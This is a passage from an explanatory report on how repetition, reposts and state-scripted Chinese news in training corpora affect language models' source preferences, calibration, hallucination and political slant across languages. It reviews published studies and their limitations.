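The texts with no known source were also deliberately odd and conspiratorial, unlike a good article with its byline removed. To check the results on more ordinary text, Ahdritz and Kleiman paired 413 real news articles from unreliable websites with Reuters reports on the same events, and gave the two articles in each pair conflicting versions of an invented detail, such as the colour of a politician's shirt. GPT-4o's failure rate rose from an average of 20% on the synthetic documents to 29% on the real articles, and Llama's rose from 32% to 43%. They suggest this is because the real articles were more alike in style.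 If so, a model can easily mistake a fluent repost of a false story for a reliable report, or a clumsy copy of a true story for an unreliable one.

Gemini's failure rate on the news articles was 24%, but it answered "I don't know" in 22% of cases, so it seldom gave the wrong detail. When asked to explain, it usually rated the Reuters report as more trustworthy, yet it still did not use the report to answer. Ahdritz and Kleiman argue that such gaps are unsurprising because models learn from pretraining text without source information and have to judge it mostly by style. They did not test this explanation, but they propose training with addresses as a possible remedy.

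### When repetition outweighs the source

*Whose Facts Win?*, published in January 2026, tested how 13 open models from four developers choose between conflicting sources. It used 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, buildings, companies and other subjects, so the models could not know the answers beforehand. To isolate the influence of the sources, the researchers asked each question with and without them:

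source preference = P(answer A with sources shown) − P(answer A without sources)

For example, suppose a model choosing between 1928 and 1931 gives 1931 a probability of 50% when neither date has a source. If that rises to 65% when 1931 comes from a government agency and 1928 from a social-media user, the model prefers the agency by 15 percentage points.

All 13 models favoured information with a named source over information marked as having no source. Deleting Lin's name from an article could therefore make a model less likely to use the article, even though the text is the same. Among types of source, the models generally ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social-media users last. All of them also favoured newspapers with higher circulation and users with more followers. A large site that reposts an article may have an advantage over the little-known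 writer who wrote it.

These preferences did not always match the models' answers about credibility. The researchers asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, and made 195 comparisons across source types and models. In 139 of them, the preference in the model's answer matched the one in its behaviour but was stronger. In 38, the two preferences were opposite. A chatbot's answer about whether a site is reliable is therefore an uncertain guide to how it will use that site.

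Repetition reversed the ranking. The researchers set a government agency's version of a fact against a social-media version and presented the latter in three ways:

| How the social-media version appeared | Average shift towards it |
|---|---|
| Twice, from the same user | 30 points |
| Twice, from two different users | 34 points |
| Once, with two users named as sources | 6 points |

In the first two cases, all the models came to favour the social-media version. Attributing the repeated text to a second user added little to the effect of repetition, and when two users were named above a single copy, the models still preferred the agency. The models also usually favoured repeated information with no source over a single version with a source.

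A search tool that finds several reposts of the same article could recreate the second case. If the tool merged the copies before adding them to the prompt and listed the sites that carried the text, the prompt would be closer to the third case. Rewritten reposts are harder to merge than the identical tables in the experiment.

Additional training can also reduce the effect of repetition. The researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 to give the same probabilities when a statement appeared twice as the original model gave when it appeared once. Together with an instruction to consider the sources, this reduced the effect by almost 80%, including for types of source not included in the training.

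The experiment used only English prompts, with newspaper titles and personal names based on American ones. The researchers expect that other languages may produce a different ranking. MeCo and the two studies by Fan's teams also used English corpora, so their results may not apply to training on Chinese text. A Chinese version of the source test would need more categories, because a WeChat public account can belong to a ministry, a newspaper, a company or an amateur such as Lin.

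## Repetition, hallucination and confidence

A model may give a wrong date for an event with high confidence if it has seen only copies of that date, or make one up if it has seen no date at all. Researchers call plausible but false statements hallucinations. Reposts can affect both problems because they make some claims more common and leave fewer facts that appear only once in the corpus. A mathematical result links hallucination to the share of facts that appear only once.

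### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of poor calibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence, often ten equal ranges called bins. They then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

expected calibration error = sum over all bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |share correct − average confidence|

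Suppose a model answers 100 questions about when Chinese bridges opened. For 60 of them, reposts have made one date dominant, and the model gives that date with 90% confidence, but only 45 of the 60 answers (75%) are right. For the other 40, its confidence is 60% and 24 answers (60%) are right. Weighting each group's gap between confidence and accuracy by its share of the questions gives a calibration error of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, or 9%.

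A low calibration error does not make a model useful. Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every day is well calibrated.

Results also depend on how researchers measure confidence. They can use the probabilities the model assigns to the answer's tokens, ask the same question many times and count how often the answer recurs, or have the model state its confidence in words or numbers.

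### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala's result concerns arbitrary facts, which a model cannot work out from other facts. Examples are what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday and, more or less, the year a county bridge opened. The answer to a sum is not arbitrary, because a model can learn the rules of arithmetic.

For arbitrary facts, a well-calibrated model that writes freely must hallucinate at a rate at least close to the monofact rate, which is the share of fact statements in the corpus that state a fact found only once there. The simplest version of the formula holds with a probability of at least 99%:

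hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of plausible false statements) − 7 ÷ √(number of training documents)

The last two terms are usually tiny. With a billion documents, the final one is about 0.0002. The hallucination rate is therefore at least roughly the monofact rate minus miscalibration.

The proof uses the Good-Turing estimate. If 40% of the statements collected so far contain a fact that appears only once, about 40% of future statements will contain a fact that has not appeared yet. A calibrated model matches natural text, so it assigns about 40% of its probability to statements it has never seen. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which are far more numerous, so false statements get nearly all of that probability.

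"Miscalibration" here means the difference between how often a model writes a statement and how often that statement occurs in natural text. Expected calibration error compares confidence with correctness, so a calibration error measured on a quiz cannot be used in the formula.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- Each document states at most one arbitrary fact, and the documents are independent samples from a world that does not change.
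- All the training text is true.
- Plausible false statements vastly outnumber true ones.
- After training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, and no unseen fact is much more common than the others.
- The model writes without a prompt.

*Innovation* (2026) explains that without the assumption about how common the unseen facts are, the error term grows with the number of training documents, so the formula gives no guarantee for a large enough corpus.

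Later tuning can reduce hallucination by making a model less calibrated, so Kalai and Vempala do not conclude that hallucination is inevitable. They also see no statistical reason for models to invent the titles of books and articles, because most real titles appear many times on the web.

### What reposts do to the count

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 fact statements, and 400 facts appear exactly once. The monofact rate is 400 ÷ 1,000, or 40%. Other websites then copy 200 of those 400 statements once each. The corpus now has 1,200 statements and 200 facts that appear once, so the rate falls to 17%, although the copies add no new evidence. Kalai and Vempala count facts by meaning, so reworded reposts lower the rate as much as identical copies.

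The lower rate does not mean that the corpus covers more of the world's facts. The estimate assumes that writers state facts independently, in which case frequent repetition suggests that few facts are missing. Copies are not independent, so they don't provide this evidence. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that real training data contains duplicates and does not meet this assumption.

If we instead ignore the copies when counting, the monofact rate stays at 40%. The copying then shows up as miscalibration, because a model trained on the larger corpus writes the 200 copied facts more often than independent writers would. Under either analysis, the model may hallucinate less, but it has learned no additional facts.

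The example illustrates only the count. With 1,000 documents, the last term of the formula is 0.22, so the minimum hallucination rate the formula guarantees is at most 18%, not 40%, even for a perfectly calibrated model.

Deduplication raises the monofact rate. Suppose the other 600 statements in the original corpus are three identical copies of each of 200 facts. Removing the extra copies leaves 600 statements, each stating a different fact, so the rate is 100%. In a real corpus, many facts also appear in different words, and deduplication usually keeps those versions.

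### Repeating examples on purpose

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared, in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They began with very simple models that predict each item in a record from the one before it. The records came from a film database and listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration rose too, so a hallucination rate below the monofact rate is consistent with the formula.

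Giving extra weight to 312 records, about 6% of the training data, halved hallucination in some cases. Giving every record the same extra weight had no effect because their relative frequencies stayed the same, so the effect depends on repeating some records more than others.

In their main experiments, Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four language models, two from Google's T5 family and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-2, on invented biographies. Each biography had seven details, such as birth date, college and employer. Models trained on data with fewer monofacts (facts that appear only once) hallucinated less. In further runs, they repeated a small share of the examples several times, either at the start or at the end of training.

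| Models | Extra copies at the start | Extra copies at the end |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Small and T5-Large | Little or no change in hallucination | Less hallucination |
| GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large | 8–10% less hallucination | More hallucination |

The often-quoted 40% reduction comes from T5-Small, when 5% of the examples appeared ten times each in the last third of training. The GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, gained much less. Extra copies at both the start and the end of training did not help any of the models.

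Miao and Kearns suggest that repetition makes a model overconfident about the repeated examples. The model then generates those examples more often and makes fewer uncertain statements, which are the most likely to be false. They warn that the model may also bring up the repeated facts where they do not belong.

The extra copies reduced hallucination in free writing but did not improve answers to questions. When the researchers gave T5-Small the start of a sentence, such as "[Name]'s birthday is", its error rate stayed about the same after the extra copies. Without them, the error rate kept falling slowly, but hallucination in free writing remained high. The extra copies would therefore probably not help someone who asks when Heron Bridge opened.

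These results still challenge the blanket removal of duplicates, because repeating some true statements may make a model less likely to invent things. FineWeb2's builders also repeat documents, based on how many copies each had, but for a different reason. However, Miao and Kearns chose the repeated examples at random from true statements, whereas websites repost whatever attracts readers. They also fine-tuned small existing models instead of pretraining new ones.

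A low monofact rate also has a drawback. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences. Models whose training data had more monofacts found more correct answers that were not in the data. The researchers argue that discoveries and hallucinations both come from the probability a model assigns to unseen statements. This drawback matters less for arbitrary facts, such as a bridge's opening date.

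Both the theory and the experiments assume that all the training text is true, so their results may not hold when the repeated statement is false. In the toy count, 260 websites reprinted 1928, the wrong date for Heron Bridge. Those copies would make a model less likely to invent a date such as 1937, but more likely to give 1928. Miao and Kearns count every false statement as a hallucination, so by their measure this repetition could increase the hallucination rate. Anyone who looked only at how often each statement appears would see the same apparent improvement whether the copied date was right or wrong.

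### Confidence in Chinese and other languages

*Chinese SimpleQA* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) is a set of 3,000 short factual questions in Chinese. In its calibration test, models were asked to state their confidence from 0 to 100, and all of them were overconfident when they stated a confidence above 50. Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones from the same family. The paper shows these results as curves and doesn't give figures for the calibration error.

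It did publish how often the models gave wrong answers and how often they gave no full answer:

| Model | Wrong | No full answer |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 24.0% | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 26.4% | 27.4% |
| Doubao-pro-32k (ByteDance) | 27.8% | 10.3% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 39.3% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | 44.5% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 61.5% | 0.9% |

These models are now at least two years old, and the error rates are higher than they would be on ordinary questions because the team had removed questions that four strong models all answered correctly. The table still shows that models with similar knowledge can differ greatly in how often they risk a wrong answer. Doubao answered 62% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 59%, but GPT-4o was wrong far more often because it almost always gave an answer.

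Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) separated widely known facts from local ones in *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering*. They took questions in nine languages, including Chinese, Korean and Arabic, from Wikipedia articles on global subjects, which existed in many languages, and on local subjects, which existed in only one. The table gives the average calibration error of 12 models, based on their stated confidence.

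| Language of the question | Global facts | Local facts |
|---|---|---|
| Original language | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| English translation | 0.06 | 0.48 |

An error of 0.50 means that stated confidence and accuracy differed by 50 percentage points on average. Translation halved the error on global facts but hardly changed it on local ones, so the models probably struggled with local questions mainly because they lacked the knowledge, not because they misunderstood the language. Local facts may also be more obscure, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the amount of text about them. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored highest on local Chinese questions, with 52. GPT-4o scored 24 on them, although it had the highest average across the nine languages.

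### The effect of less text

A broader study supports a link between calibration and the amount of available text. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models with 7 to 14 billion parameters in more than 100 languages. They used multiple-choice questions and measured a model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen option. The table gives the calibration error on exam questions in English and 14 other languages.

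| Model family | English | Average of the other languages |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 (Meta) | 4.6% | 23.1% |
| DeepSeek | 9.1% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 12.1% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5 (Alibaba) | 15.8% | 21.2% |
| Phi (Microsoft) | 20.5% | 27.1% |
| Aya (Cohere) | 20.7% | 26.8% |
| Mistral | 23.9% | 34.2% |
| Olmo 3 (Allen Institute for AI) | 28.7% | 27.2% |

English had the lower error in every family except Olmo 3. In a reading test covering 122 languages, LLaMA3's confidence was generally more reliable in languages with a larger share of Common Crawl (a rank correlation of about 0.6). The two Qwen generations fit this pattern. The gap between English and the other languages shrank from 5.5 points in Qwen2.5 to 1.6 in Qwen3, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, up from 18 trillion in 29. Other improvements in Qwen3 could also have contributed.

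The results for Chinese are less clear. LLaMA3's error there was 41.9%, the highest of all 15 languages, but it answered only 23.1% of the questions correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It got 43.0% in Japanese and 27.4% in Yoruba, a West African language with far less text online. A fault in how the test worked with Chinese is a more likely explanation than a lack of Chinese text. Aya had a lower error in Chinese (17.1%) than in English.

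A poorly calibrated model can be overconfident or underconfident. LLaMA3 tended to be underconfident outside English. Aya was overconfident in every language, with an average confidence of 77% and an accuracy of 49%. Less text may make a model's confidence less reliable, but it does not determine whether that confidence is too high or too low.

### The effect of later tuning

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six pairs of base and tuned models. On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points and calibration error by 13.1. Formatting the questions as a chat, as commercial chatbots do, added another 2.7 points of calibration error. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) compared three pairs in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* and likewise found that tuning raised confidence with little change in accuracy.

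*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that tuning models in widely used languages also makes them more confident in other languages. The tuning data contained no Yoruba, yet confidence on Yoruba questions rose while accuracy stayed the same. The table shows averages over 42 languages for models tuned on one set of example instructions and answers.

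| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Calibration error, before → after | Error with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B (Google) | 32.6% → 37.2% | 5.1% → 31.7% | 4.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.4% → 37.2% | 4.1% → 5.3% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 43.1% → 43.9% | 2.3% → 7.1% | 3.2% |

Label smoothing trains the model to give the correct token slightly less than all the probability and spread the rest over the other tokens. It removed most of the calibration error that tuning had added, with almost no loss of accuracy. On a harder test in 29 languages, though, tuning slightly lowered Mistral's calibration error.

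Zhou and colleagues found further evidence that a shortage of text is only part of the problem. In most languages other than English, a model's confidence was more reliable a few layers before the end than in the final layer. Averaging the confidence from suitable layers for each language reduced LLaMA3's mean error from 22.4% to 6.0%. The model therefore contained better information about its own reliability than its final output showed. The researchers suggest that English-centred training distorts the last layers, but they did not test this by training a model without an English focus.

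Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared English with six other languages, including Chinese and Japanese. Tuning improved the calibration of confidence stated in words or numbers, but worsened calibration based on token probabilities and repeated answers. Token probabilities were still the best calibrated measure, and stated numbers were the worst. English was the best calibrated language overall.

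Readers of different languages also interpret the same degree of certainty differently. When Terranova and colleagues showed people answers that a model had written to sound highly certain, Japanese speakers rated them as less certain than speakers of the other six languages did. Only seven to ten people per language gave usable ratings, so the result is preliminary. A chatbot that simply translates its English expressions of confidence could still mislead its users.

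### The missing measurement of reposts

None of these studies relates the number of reposts to calibration in a non-English model. The studies that compare languages do not count the copies of each fact in the training text, and Miao and Kearns, who controlled the number of copies, used English biographies. A high calibration error in Chinese or Korean is therefore not evidence that reposting caused it.

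Training pushes a model's probabilities towards how often claims appear in its data. The existing evidence therefore suggests that reposting will harm calibration most where websites copy without checking, and little where the copied claims are usually correct.

Researchers could test this with a Chinese base model whose corpus is public. They would group facts by how many copies and how many independent sources each has, then compare the model's confidence with its accuracy in each group. They would also need to compare facts of similar fame, because famous facts have both more copies and more independent sources.

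### Confident answers that fail under pressure

Even an answer that a model gives every time may be easy to overturn. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected 995 questions that Alibaba's Qwen3-30B had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context to the prompt, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. For example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis when the prompt said that several other AI agents had chosen him.

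Xu and colleagues then tested whether a model holds on to a fact more firmly when it also knows related facts. For each question, they wrote about eight others on the same subject and calculated a score:

score = (share of correct answers to the main question) × (geometric mean of the shares for the related questions)

Suppose a model always dates Heron Bridge to 1931. If it answers three related questions correctly in 90%, 90% and 10% of attempts, its score is 1 × (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1)^(1/3), or about 0.43. If it scored 90% on all three, its score would be 0.90. Asking only the main question repeatedly would not reveal any difference between the two cases.

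The score helped to predict which answers would last. The researchers compared the top and bottom 35% of questions by score, all of which the models had answered with perfect consistency. When other agents argued for a wrong answer or discussed a misleading subject, accuracy fell as follows:

| Model | Fall for high scores | Fall for low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0 points | 25.7 points |
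| Qwen3-30B | 17.6 points | 28.8 points |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 11.3 points | 22.6 points |
| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7 points | 28.3 points |

Like repeated posts in a prompt, opposing voices did more harm as their number grew. Qwen3's accuracy fell from 76% to 60% on low-scoring questions and from 90% to 80% on high-scoring ones.

A fact learned from identical reposts may be especially fragile, because the copies add nothing about related subjects. O'Neill and colleagues found that models often recite such facts without being able to use them, which is consistent with this. However, Xu and colleagues took their questions from English collections and did not trace them back to the training text, so their test has yet to be run on Chinese facts with known numbers of copies. They found that training a model to give the same answer in varied contexts made newly learned facts about 30% less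 fragile.

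## State-scripted news as a traced case

Researchers can rarely trace a repost from its author to a model, because most copies omit the source and the original may be inside an app. News that the Chinese government writes for newspapers is an exception, because researchers have large collections of the original texts. They can search a corpus for copies and then look for traces of them in finished models. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in six connected studies, published in Nature as *State media control influences large language models*. They call the material "state-coordinated media", meaning news text that a government scripts or selects and that many outlets carry.

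### How a script becomes news

The Publicity Department of the Chinese Communist Party supervises China's press. On some subjects, the department or another central body directs newspapers to print the government's text as one of their own articles. Both party and commercial papers do this. The practice is a strict form of official copy (*tonggao*), and readers of a commercial paper may have no way of knowing that officials wrote the article.

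In an earlier project, some of the same researchers looked for scripts among about 10 million articles that Chinese newspapers published from 2012 to 2022. They classed 530,694 of them, about 5%, as scripted. The count is a statistical prediction, since the government publishes no list of its scripts. The most widely printed scripts appeared in at least 30 of 46 newspapers on a single day.

Waight and colleagues added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping. Alibaba developed it, reportedly with the Publicity Department. The app openly carries approved content, whereas the scripts are covert. After removing duplicates, the team had about 622,000 articles from the two sources.

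### Searching a corpus for the scripts

The first study compared these articles with the 189.5 million Chinese documents in CulturaX. Like MinHash, the method breaks each text into overlapping runs of five words. It then calculates the cosine similarity of two texts, which, if no run occurs twice in the same text, is:

cosine similarity = (runs found in both texts) ÷ √(runs in the first × runs in the second)

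The team counted a script and a web page as a match if they scored 0.2 or more. Suppose a script has 400 runs and a web page has 1,600. The square root of their product is 800, so the two match if they share at least 160 runs, which is 40% of the script and 10% of the page. A complete copy of the script would match even if the page were 25 times as long as the script. The team set the threshold this low because pages in CulturaX often contain advertisements and several unrelated texts.

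Deduplication would almost never link the two texts in this example, because their Jaccard similarity is only about 0.09. Near-duplicates had already been removed from CulturaX, so the study counts copies that survived this step.

To check the threshold, two research assistants read pairs of documents with different degrees of overlap and judged whether one text was copied from the other or both were copied from a third. Among pairs with overlap scores between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant saw copying in 85.6% and the other in 94.8%. Both percentages were higher for pairs with more overlap. Some matches near the threshold are therefore probably false. The assistants checked only scripted news, not articles from the app.

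More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text in CulturaX. That is about five for every article in the two collections. The rate was much higher among documents that mentioned particular leaders, institutions or other political terms, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98%. It was highest for plenums, the meetings of the party's Central Committee. Documents about football or the weather matched at close to the overall rate. State-coordinated text is therefore far more common in the documents from which a model learns about Chinese politics than in the Chinese text overall.

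Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* uses the same figure to report that state-produced news is 41 times more common in such a corpus than Chinese Wikipedia. But this compares pages on any website that contain some state text with pages on Wikipedia's own website, leaving out copies of Wikipedia elsewhere. When Waight and colleagues searched for text from Wikipedia articles in the same way as for the scripts, 0.13% of documents matched. By this fairer comparison, state-coordinated text was still about 12 times as common.

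The 1.64% leaves out most ordinary state news. The team also compared a sample of CulturaX with 7.2 million articles from the state news agency Xinhua and about 90,000 transcripts of the evening television news. The match rates were higher, including for football and the weather. Much of that material is routine reporting, so matches with it are a weaker sign of political direction than matches with the scripts.

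### What the 12% figure shows about copying

Known Chinese government and news websites supplied 12.2% of the matching documents, compared with 7.64% of all Chinese documents in CulturaX. A model builder who excluded those websites would still have kept most of the matching text.

The ten websites with the most matches are mostly predictable, such as Xinhua, the party newspaper People's Daily and the government's main portal. But they also include a biotechnology company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. The ten sites together account for less than 1% of all matches, so the copies are scattered over a very large number of sites.

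The other 88% may include pages from news sites as well as reposts by private websites. The team identified news sites from a commercial list of 3,383 in mainland China, which may have left some out, and foreign news sites that quoted a script would also fall outside the 12%. A page's address does not show whether the page credited its source, so a company website that reprints a Xinhua report under Xinhua's name counts the same as one that deletes the name.

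Most matching pages share only sections with a script. The assistants most often found that the two documents had no common subject because the web page mixed several texts. Waight and colleagues think some matches arise because sites have to carry the scripts, but more come from officials, companies and other writers repeating standard political phrases that the state introduced. The figure therefore shows that government wording spreads far beyond government websites, but not how much of this happens through reposting. A search for long identical passages would separate reposting from repeated phrases better than a threshold of 0.2.

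### Phrases that models have memorised

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training corpora, so the second study looked for traces of the scripts in their models. Models can reproduce only a small part of their training text, mostly passages that occurred many times. The team therefore used a statistical method to select 1,000 20-word sequences typical of state-coordinated media, and about as many typical of other Chinese text in CulturaX. They gave five models the first ten words of each sequence and compared the continuations with the real endings. A continuation counted as memorised if its edit distance from the real ending was less than 0.4 times the length of the longer of the two.

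The models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a share at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. With a stricter limit of 0.2, the rate fell by about half. The team chose phrases that were likely to have been memorised, so these percentages do not estimate how much state media the models were trained on.

Political slogans may simply be easy to complete, even for someone who has never read the article. To test this, Waight and colleagues took a sample of CulturaX and measured the entropy of each opening, which is higher when the ending is harder to predict:

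entropy = −(sum over all endings of p × log p)

Here p is the share of occurrences with a given ending. Entropy is zero when an opening always has the same ending, as was the case for 44% of the ordinary openings but only about 6% of the state ones. The state phrases were harder to complete, so predictability does not explain why models recited them as often as the ordinary ones. They were also much rarer in the sample, with a median of 89 occurrences, compared with 3,469 for the ordinary phrases. Commercial developers may use more state text than CulturaX contains, or may remove more of the boilerplate that makes up many of the ordinary phrases.

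Some of that boilerplate comes from reposting. Several of the ordinary phrases that models completed were notices that a website had reprinted an article to spread information and did not necessarily endorse its views. Some completions matched the real ending exactly. Commercial models have therefore learned the standard disclaimer of Chinese reposting sites, which often does not name the original source.

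The team also tested longer passages. It took 6,499 articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day, chose three sentences at random from each, and gave the models the first half. At least one model reproduced the rest of 37 different passages closely enough to count. Some of these, such as condolence telegrams, are weak evidence of memorization because a model could apply the same formula to any disaster. Others are harder to explain without memory of the text. Three models continued a 2015 report on an interest rate cut almost word for word, with the correct new rates of 5.1% for loans and 2.25% for deposits.

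Memorisation shows that the wording was in the models' training data, but not which source it came from. A model could have learned the interest-rate report from Xinhua, from one of the newspapers or from a site that copied either.

### Further training on scripted news

A model can recite a slogan without letting it influence its other answers. The third study tested for such an influence in Llama 2 13B, a model from Meta with public weights and very little Chinese in its training text. The researchers continued its pretraining on one of three collections:

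- scripted news articles;
- other articles from the same state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripts by broad topic, year and length;
- Chinese documents from CulturaX that had little or no overlap with state-coordinated media.

The researchers saved a copy of each model after every 6,400 training examples, up to 64,000. They gave every copy the same brief tuning, mostly in English, so that it could answer questions, and then asked it 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's answer. By chance, this would happen half the time.

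After 6,400 examples of scripted news, the new answer was the more favourable one in almost 80% of comparisons. This figure does not measure how much more favourable each answer was, but the team's example shows that the change could be large. The table summarises the answers given after 64,000 examples to the question of whether China is an autocracy.

| Further training | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
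| Scripted news | No, China is a democracy whose system reflects the will of the people |
| Other state-controlled news | No, it is a socialist state with a mixed system |
| Other Chinese web text | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |

The most informative part of the experiment is the comparison between the scripted articles and other news from the same newspapers. The two collections had similar topics and dates, so the scripted articles' greater effect probably came from how they were written. But the topics were as broad as "local politics", so paired articles could be about different events.

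Ordinary Chinese web text also made the answers more favourable, though less so than the scripts, so part of the scripts' effect comes from training on any Chinese text. The researchers had removed documents that clearly overlapped with state media, but the people who wrote the rest may still have been patriotic, cautious or subject to censorship.

The influence was strongest when the questions were in Chinese. It carried over to Traditional Chinese and Japanese, and less to Korean, in the same order as the number of tokens each shares with simplified Chinese. English answers also shifted, but less. This resembles the partial transfer from English to Russian that Churina and colleagues found.

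Several features of the experiment probably exaggerate the effect. The team trained the model on the scripts last, just before tuning, and later text influences a model more than earlier text. This stage also contained only scripts, whereas scripts are a small part of a real corpus. The effect became smaller when the team translated the tuning examples into Chinese. But repeating the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B led to the same conclusions, so the result did not depend on one old model. The experiment shows that scripted news can change a model's answers, but does not estimate how much it has changed the answers of commercial models.

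### The same question in Chinese and English

If commercial models learned from state-coordinated media, and mostly in Chinese, they should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, the team asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers to hide which language each prompt had used. Nine research assistants then chose the answer that reflected better on its subject. They chose the one from the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time on average for questions about China, and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for questions about other countries.

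A larger test used 828 questions about six countries, with language models as judges. The table gives the results for questions about China.

| Model | Chinese prompt gave the more favourable answer |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 68.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 88.2% |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 84.0% |

Language models can be unreliable judges, so the researchers had three people label a sample of the pairs and used those labels to correct the results, which hardly changed.

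The results for other countries count against the possibility that Chinese answers are more favourable about everything, for instance because politeness or translation makes them sound warmer. The models showed no clear preference for Chinese-language answers about the United States or the United Kingdom. Several did describe Russia and North Korea more favourably in Chinese, which fits the idea that the models reflect what Chinese media write about friendly governments. The average of 52.8% combines some questions about other countries where the assistants clearly preferred the Chinese answer with others where they clearly preferred the English one.

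Chinese writers may simply be more favourable to China, as writers in many countries may be to their own, and this explanation is harder to rule out. English text about China is also slanted, so the gap does not show which answer is closer to the truth. The third study found that scripts have an effect beyond ordinary Chinese text, but commercial models are trained on both, and the fourth study cannot show how much of the gap comes from each.

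The fifth study repeated the test with questions from real users. It used 822 Chinese prompts that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 questions from Zhihu and Baidu's question-and-answer site. All four models were again more favourable in Chinese. The team estimates that only about 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat began with a prompt on Chinese politics. In about half of those, the user wanted help writing something, such as a school essay, and might pass the model's wording on to other readers.

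### Thirty-seven countries

The last study looked for the same pattern elsewhere, in 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, so that one country's media strongly influence text in that language. Armenia and Japan are on the list, but Iran and South Korea are not. The researchers asked four models roughly 134 questions about each country, its institutions and its leaders, in both English and the national language. They compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, a yearly ranking by Reporters Without Borders.

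In countries with little press freedom, such as Turkmenistan and Vietnam, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable than those in English. In the freest countries, mostly Nordic and Baltic, there was little difference, or answers in the national language were less favourable. This is evidence against the explanation that people everywhere write well of their own country, since that alone should also make answers about Sweden more favourable in Swedish than in English.

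The finding is still a correlation. Countries with a free press also tend to be richer and better governed, and perhaps have more online text per person. A model that knows little Turkmen might give bland, positive answers for that reason alone. To test this, the team asked questions about the United States and China in the same languages. Answers about the United States did not become more favourable as press freedom fell, so the languages of less free countries do not produce praise for every government. Answers in these languages did show some tendency to favour China.

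The pattern also held with other measures of media freedom, and generally when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language. It was much weaker for questions about individual leaders, particularly in the Claude models, which often avoided judging politicians. The team had searched a corpus for Chinese government text but did not do the same for any of the 37 countries. The index measures things such as the safety of journalists, not the amount of state text online. The evidence linking press freedom to training text therefore comes from the Chinese case.

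A dataset from October 2026 contains 118 million state media articles from 136 countries, so researchers could use it to repeat the search in many other languages. But most of these articles are probably ordinary state news, like Xinhua's, so a match would not show that a government had scripted the text.

Waight and colleagues also tested their explanation on a subject with little connection to press freedom. Health ministries publish vaccination schedules in fixed wording that many websites repeat. The team asked three models, in the main languages of 59 countries, at what age children should receive particular doses. All three gave the American schedule most often, 65% to 78% of the time. Where a country's schedule differed from the American one, GPT-4o gave the country's own age in an estimated 8% of cases if 60% of the language's speakers lived there, and in 17% if 98% did. Official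 text thus seems to have more influence when few other countries write in the same language, but in most cases the models still gave the more widely repeated American version. A parent who asks in a national language may get another country's schedule without being told so.

### Text that censorship removes

A search for matching passages can detect text that scripts add to the Chinese web, but not text that censorship removes. Ahmed and colleagues looked for websites that comply with Chinese censorship, and found 325 of 326 such sites in Common Crawl. Almost anyone who builds a corpus from this archive therefore has access to text that has passed through censorship. Because the study counted sites rather than pages, it does not show how much of the Chinese text comes from these sites or how much they had deleted.

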